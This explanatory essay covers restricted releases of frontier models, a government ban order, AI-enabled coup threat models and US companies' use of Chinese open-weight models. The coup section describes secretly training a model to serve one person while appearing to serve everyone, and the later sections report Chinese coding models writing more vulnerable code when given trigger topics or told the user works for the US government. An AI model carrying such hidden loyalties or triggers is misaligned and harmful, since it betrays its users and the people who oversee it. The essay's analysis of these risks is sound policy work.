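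Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. They differ where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. The public had no version of the model in April, but by November it had almost the full model for most work. Only Mythos users could still get help with hacking and some kinds of biology.

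### The case for restricted release

Publishing Mythos Preview in April would have given it to attackers on the same day as the people responsible for fixing Windows, Linux and Chrome. Restricted release let those people start first and also protected many who never had access. For example, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and anyone who updated the browser benefited.

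Each stronger model may renew the need for a head start. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that in November the model found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox after earlier frontier models had searched it. If this continues, organisations outside the programmes will be behind every time, though perhaps only briefly.

Wider access would not fully solve this, because these models are expensive to use. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, which few volunteer projects could pay. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers and others that protect essential services. This could help them more than a free copy of a very large model, which they would have to pay to run. But OpenAI decides who gets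 the subsidy, and they can't depend on it unless OpenAI renews the offer.

### Checking the danger

Outsiders could not verify that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to publish, but they had more evidence than they'd had with GPT-2. Britain's AISI found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on networks, and Mozilla's patches fixed real flaws. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of some findings it was keeping secret. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to work out the document's contents from it. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the document by the time it published the hash.

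A hash can't show whether a public model would have found the same flaw. Measuring that marginal risk requires access to both models. Anthropic used a marginal-risk argument against the government in June, when it argued that Fable 5 had done nothing that other public models could not do. The public had to trust Anthropic and the testers it gave access to in April, and then had to choose in June between Anthropic and officials who had published no evidence.

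Some critics blamed Anthropic for the June order. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times analysis that found about five in every 1,000 words Anthropic used in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Anthropic's warnings may have made officials more nervous, but a word count can't show what persuaded them or whether the warnings were true.

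Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that Anthropic's safety proposals also suit its business. Like Masnick, they expect mandatory testing to burden small developers most, and they note that Anthropic already does much of this work. Their argument applies less well to Glasswing, because Anthropic gave up the chance to sell its best model to millions of customers, though it did gain publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest companies.

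### Could a small group seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a much greater danger. People who seize or keep power illegally have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials, so a leader might no longer need their consent.

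Davidson and his co-authors see three ways this could happen. Officials could openly replace people with AI systems that obey one leader. Somebody could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at planning, developing weapons and hacking.

Mythos and Astra were far from giving anyone that kind of advantage, because two competing companies had similar models and hundreds of organisations could use at least one of them. But the staff who control a model before its release can use it without the safeguards in the public version, and they may have a stronger model that nobody outside the company knows about. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model in the attack on Hugging Face.

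The June order fits the political part of the worry more closely. In one evening officials made a company withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people, and two weeks later they approved a list of organisations that could use its most powerful version. There is no public evidence that they left anyone out for political reasons, but they had the opportunity, and the administration had already clashed with Anthropic. Bove reports that earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

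### What open weights would and would not prevent

If the government cut a newspaper, a court or an opposition party off from every closed American model, each could still run an open one. Open weights are a good protection against this kind of slow exclusion, because even a model six months behind the frontier can search documents, check a budget or help secure a network.

They would help much less against a sudden seizure of power, particularly if AI were improving quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the usefulness of the best model doubles every year. A group with a six-month lead then has a model about 1.4 times as useful as everyone else's. If usefulness doubles every month, the same lead makes the group's model 64 times as useful. Davidson and his co-authors worry that a developer could use AI to speed up its own research, and a fixed lag in months would matter most in that case.

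The group might also have far more computing power. A company with large data centres could run thousands of copies of a model for every copy its opponents could afford, so it would have a large advantage even if both sides had the weights. Open weights could also help the plotters, because no outside developer could notice what they were doing and cut off their access.

A law that allows open weights doesn't require anyone to publish them. Anthropic and OpenAI could have kept Mythos and Astra restricted even under a law with no limits on open weights. If Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs, or China's government stopped them, open models would offer less protection against a few companies controlling the best models, even if American law stayed the same.

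### Other ways to limit exclusive access

Outside auditors could check who uses a developer's most powerful models internally and for what. With access to the weights and training records, they could also look for a hidden loyalty, which an ordinary user would be unlikely to find. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing, but in November Anthropic was still vetting applicants itself. An auditor appointed only by the developer or the president would be a weak check on whoever appointed it.

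Sharing access among rival institutions would address the danger more directly. Whenever the White House got access to a restricted model, congressional investigators could get it the same day, with enough computing power to use it. The courts and several independent security organisations could have access too. This would give dangerous abilities to more people than a single secret project would, but to far fewer than publishing the weights would.

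Rules on government use could limit what officials do with the model once they have it. In an essay published the day before the June order, Amodei proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and strengthening privacy protections. Yao and Guo object that the weapons ban would not apply outside the United States. That objection is serious if the aim is to protect people everywhere, but the ban would still cover domestic use, which matters most in a coup. A company can also refuse to let the government use its models this way, as Anthropic did, but the government may then find another supplier that allows it.

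The process for restricting a model needs rules as well. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that requires a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Such a law could also require officials to publish their criteria for granting access during a restriction, and let excluded organisations appeal to a judge. The organisations missing from the June list had no obvious way to challenge the decision.

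## American companies that run Chinese open models

Most businesses want a model that can answer customers, write code or summarise documents at a reasonable price, and don't need one as powerful as Mythos. By 2026 many American companies were using Chinese open-weight models for this work. In April two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, began investigating the practice. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, they also examined whether American strategy was leaving businesses to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

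The chairmen published their findings on 20 November as a warning about dependence on China. The findings are also evidence on whether open weights limit corporate control, because the companies they investigated could either rent closed models or keep their own copies of open ones.

### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* counts 13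 models in use at Airbnb in 2025, including some from OpenAI and Google.

DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families and had spent at least $5,000 running each one. That is a small sum for a large delivery company, so the 25 deployments are better evidence that DoorDash experimented widely than that it relied heavily on Chinese models.

Anysphere, which makes the popular programming tool Cursor, built Cursor's flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. Anysphere has since told the committees that it will "explore phasing out" Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August in a $60 billion deal, and the two companies develop the Grok models together. If Anysphere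 builds its next model on a closed version of Grok, it will have replaced another company's open model with its owner's closed one.

All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb said that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility", according to Uren's (2026) Lawfare article, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no contract with one. Their spending on running these models went to hardware and cloud suppliers.

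### How much Americans use open models

The most often quoted figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes each request to the model the customer picks. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that Americans sent through it went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

This figure could be too high or too low. It probably overstates open models' share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But it also leaves out every company that runs a model on its own machines, which is why the committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

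Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026 and American models for 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a company may download a model many times for testing and never use it, or download it once and serve millions of customers.

Some of the figures in circulation are wrong. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz was reported as saying that 80% of American AI start-ups used Chinese models. He later explained that he meant 80% of those that used open models, or between 16% and 24% of all American AI start-ups.

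Figures on spending differ greatly from figures on tokens. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers another American routing service, which businesses use in their finished products.

| Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models from four Chinese developers | 36% | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | 30% | 65% |
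| Everyone else | 34% | 26% |

Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, ignoring discounts, and counts open models only when their developers serve them. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. But Vercel's choices alone can't explain such a large difference between the columns. Businesses were sending a lot of routine work to open models and paying Anthropic for work where quality mattered more.

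### What the price gap means for a monthly bill

The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones, though the typical gap is much smaller. Vercel's figures imply that the average Anthropic token cost about nine times as much as the average token from the four Chinese developers. In July, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) found that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper.

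A low price per token also doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. On Vercel's gateway, Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5, because customers gave it longer jobs. Even on the same job, a cheap model that needs several attempts can cost more than an expensive one that succeeds on the first try.

The chairmen's report leaves out the cost of running a model privately, so this example uses invented figures. A closed model costs $3 per million tokens, and an open model run by a hosting company costs $0.10, which is the full 30-fold gap. The business could instead rent a server with eight chips at $2 an hour each, or $11,680 for a 730-hour month, and pay $5,000 for a quarter of an engineer's time. In this example, one server can handle all the work.

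| Tokens per month | Closed model | Open model from a host | Open model on its own rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $3,000 | $100 | $16,680 |
| 10 billion | $30,000 | $1,000 | $16,680 |
| 100 billion | $300,000 | $10,000 | $16,680 |

The business's own server would be cheaper than the closed model only above about 5.6 billion tokens a month, and cheaper than the host only above about 167 billion. A host can charge so little because it keeps its machines busy with many customers' work. A spare server, in case the first failed, would raise the business's bill to $28,360, and at 10 billion tokens it would save almost nothing compared with the closed model.

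Small companies benefit from open weights mainly through competition between hosts. A company that would pay less to use a host may still reasonably choose its own server for privacy and control. The weights are free to download, but the company must then pay for the server and its upkeep.

### Are these companies dependent on China?

In their foreword, Moolenaar and Garbarino compare Chinese AI models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee fear that models will be even harder to remove, since people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

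The Composer 2 case supports this argument's point about hidden origins. A bank that had decided against Chinese models could have used one through Cursor without knowing it. But DoorDash's evidence suggests that dependence is limited. The company said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. That is much faster than replacing radio equipment on thousands of towers, which takes years.

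A supplier also has less power over a customer who already has the weights. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Airbnb's assistant would keep working. Airbnb would have to look elsewhere for improvements, but only before the old model became a competitive disadvantage. When a closed model becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June, its customers have to find another one that day.

The chairmen's security concerns vary in strength. Running Qwen on American servers greatly reduces the chance that customer data will reach China, as the committees acknowledge. The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for some of the same model families. The tenders show that the models are useful to the military, but Airbnb's use of Qwen gives the military nothing it didn't already have.

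The quality of the code these models write is a more serious concern. The Manhattan Institute describes a 2025 test by CrowdStrike in which mentioning topics such as Tibet made DeepSeek R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the user worked for the US government. These findings should concern a contractor that uses such a model to write government software, though they may not matter to a company that uses one for customer service.

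Nobody has published evidence that the Chinese government planted a hidden flaw in any of these models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the chairmen's investigation did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or data leak at the three companies. Uren calls the committees' account of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and notes that DoorDash already treats everything a model produces as untrusted. But in Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says that companies and utilities will always ignore security to cut costs.

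### The recommendations and the new Congress

Moolenaar and Garbarino made 12 recommendations. None would forbid an ordinary American business from using a Chinese model. The main ones are:

- **An American alternative.** The government would give developers of open models computing power, testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training, and would buy the results.
- **Exclusion from government work.** Federal agencies would stop using Chinese models, and so would contractors when they work for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) mentions a narrow process for waivers.
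- **Exclusion from sensitive infrastructure.** Operators of power grids, water systems and similar services would remove the models from high-risk functions.
- **Records of origin.** An "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside a product, much as a food label lists ingredients.

The rule for contractors could also affect their work outside government. A software company that writes a program for the Navy would have to find out whether its programming tools contain a Chinese model, which is hard without records of the models' origin. The company might ban Chinese models from all its work because separating government projects from the rest would be too much trouble.

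These recommendations are not law. A bill already before Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Like Hawley's bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Excluding Chinese models from federal systems probably has the best chance of success, because it costs little and the administration has already started. An order made public in October removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, and the chairmen want to extend it to other Chinese developers.

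The American alternative has support in both parties, so it could survive a change of committee chairman. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, told Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, "We've got to lead on open-source in America and for the world." But the alternative needs money, and Uren expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to be furious if open developers are allowed to train on the answers of closed models.

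The chairmen found that the best American open model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, with six Chinese models ahead of it. If Congress excluded Chinese models before paying for better American open ones, agencies and contractors that needed a strong model would mostly buy a closed one. The purchasing rule would then shift their business to a few corporations, which is a smaller version of what opponents of bans fear.

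### Control at the expensive end of the market

By the summer of 2026, open models had come close to closed ones in general ability. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored about as high on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests, as GPT-5.2 had six months earlier. Kimi K3 then scored 57 on the same index, three points below the best closed American model. These scores are averages, and the gap in hacking ability has sometimes been wider.

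Customers paid much more for slightly more capable models. In July, when K3 came out, the average Anthropic token on Vercel's gateway cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from all other developers, up from 3.4 times in June. The return of Fable 5 explains part of the rise. Anthropic collected more than 80% of the spending on coding agents, although DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens.

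Competition had some effect on the four leading closed developers, whose combined share of spending in Vercel's data fell to 89% in July after at least seven months at 93% or more. Open developers were beginning to win expensive work, but with models that were no longer especially cheap. K3 and GLM-5.2 accounted for the gain in open models' share, and both cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

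A ban on Chinese models would therefore do the most harm where businesses use them for large amounts of routine work. Anthropic would gain less than one might expect from the token figures, because it has no model among the cheapest and some of the work would go to small closed models from OpenAI and Google. For the hardest tasks, a few American companies already take most of the money, and a ban would remove the competitors that had just started to challenge them.

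### Who supplies the open models

The market for open models depends on companies giving away models that are very expensive to develop. Chinese developers have been unusually generous in their licensing. The Manhattan Institute found that, among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases used one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American releases.

The House committees attribute this generosity partly to the Chinese state. They say leading developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and they quote researchers at a state academy who want to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to Huawei's, in which the supplier gives away the weights and sells the products around them. The U.S.-China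 Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* adds an industrial motive: cheap open models help Chinese factories and robotics companies adopt AI, and their use produces data for improving later models.

Commercial motives would explain much of this even if China had no plan to make other countries dependent on its models. A little-known company can win users quickly by publishing a good model, and Chinese developers face American limits on the chips they would need to serve customers worldwide. But it is uncertain whether these developers' business strategies will work in the long run, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. If they don't, the developers will have to charge more, publish less or rely on the state. Moonshot's demand for a separate agreement with large hosts of K3 may be an early sign of this shift.

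Chinese officials also disagree about how open the models should be. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, President Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems and the standards body has begun drafting rules for releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI and now works for OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of a model as capable as K3.

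This uncertainty affects other countries too. Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, which received government funding, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen. Nobody can take back the weights these countries already have, but both countries still need somebody to train the next generation of models.

American and European suppliers have not firmly committed to openness either. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026, then published a different model, Muse Glimmer, in August. Mistral publishes some models and sells others. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released the large open model Inkling in July, but Uren considers American open models generally worse than Chinese ones.

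NVIDIA has a steadier reason to support open models, because it sells chips to whoever runs them. It publishes its own open models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main repository for them. NVIDIA also makes most of the chips that open models run on. After the purchase, it would have little reason to make open models scarce, but it could promote those that run best on its hardware. Developers who publish models for competing chips might reasonably want a repository with a different owner.

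### Can open weights leave control where it was?

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed* (2024) that openness is a poor remedy for concentrated power. They accept that openness can make a system easier to examine, reuse and build on. But large companies dominate because they have computing power, data, development tools and access to customers, and publishing a model's weights doesn't redistribute any of these. Publishing a model may even strengthen a company's position, since the company benefits from outsiders' free work.

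Airbnb fits this argument quite well. It isn't tied to any single model developer's prices, but it still relies on a service provider's infrastructure to run Qwen. It could not have trained Qwen itself, and it has no say in what Alibaba trains next.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) rightly cites Android and Linux as evidence that profitable products can be built on open systems. Google lets anyone copy Android for free, but it bundles the operating system with its own search engine and YouTube, and it still has a great deal of control over how most phone users reach its services.

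Supporters of open models reply that a customer can have some bargaining power without owning a data centre. Any host with suitable machines can offer the same open model, so Airbnb can move Qwen from one cloud company to another. A customer who wants Claude, however, can get it only from Anthropic or a host that Anthropic approves. Competition between hosts also keeps prices down.

Businesses use this freedom to switch models. Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* reports that Oversea-Chinese Banking, a large bank in Singapore, had built about 30 internal tools with Google's Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek by August 2025. The bank said it could switch whenever it liked a new model better. Three in four of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July. Closed models also compete with each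 other there, so open weights explain only part of this switching.

Widder and her co-authors would be right that none of this gives Airbnb or the bank a share in training the strongest models. But being able to refuse a price increase is valuable to a company, even if the owners of the data centres are as powerful as before. Openness limits control most where an older or slightly weaker model is good enough. A law firm can search its files with a model from six months ago, but a software company whose competitors have the best coding agent may have to pay whatever the best one costs.

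### Remedies other than a ban

If concentration is the problem, governments can try to create more suppliers of good open models. The simplest way to start is to provide public computing power. At the price used in the earlier licensing example, 10^26 operations cost $140 million, so $1 billion could pay for the computing in about seven training runs of that size, but not for the failed experiments, data and staff behind them. A public computing centre could let universities and start-ups train specialised models and test safeguards, but it would need far more money to keep one model close to the frontier year after year.

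Direct funding of open models would concentrate the money on fewer projects. The House committees suggest using federal purchasing to guarantee early customers, and holding a competition like the DARPA challenges that helped start research on self-driving cars. As a condition of a grant, the government could require the developer to test a model before publishing it and to withhold the weights if the model failed. That would avoid a licensing law for everyone else. But officials would have to choose the recipients, and the companies with the best lobbyists might get the grants.

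Lawful distillation could let developers do much more with the same money, since they could learn from a stronger model instead of discovering everything themselves. It would also take the work of the companies that paid to build the stronger model. Those companies would want compensation, and a start-up might not be able to afford a fee high enough to satisfy them.

The Manhattan Institute instead proposes offering developers protection from antitrust law in exchange for open models. The leading developers want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and large-scale copying of their models. A developer that claimed it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided that each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The public would get open models without paying for their training, and businesses could plan around the releases.

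The proposal's weak point is how capable the released models would have to be. Suppose Chinese open models stay six months behind the best closed ones. If American developers published each model a year after its closed release, their open models would be six months behind the Chinese ones, and most businesses would keep using Qwen and Kimi. If they published after three months, their open models would be the best available, but would compete with models the developers were still selling. The Manhattan Institute concedes that only a narrow range of models would qualify, because a release has to be strong enough to beat the Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' intellectual property.

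That range would narrow if open models developed dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, because the independent evaluation would block the models that businesses most wanted. Developers would then keep their protection while publishing little in return. Suspending the protection whenever a developer missed a scheduled release would punish it for obeying the safety evaluation. It would be better to require the developer to publish the strongest version that passes, for example one trained without advanced virology, and to offer rivals and researchers low-cost access to the rest through a service.

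Protecting companies from antitrust law is also risky. Rules against collusion exist because competitors who meet to discuss one subject may end up discussing prices. The protection would have to cover only the exchange of information about threats and copying, with an outside official present. Otherwise, a measure meant to reduce concentration could help the largest companies act together.
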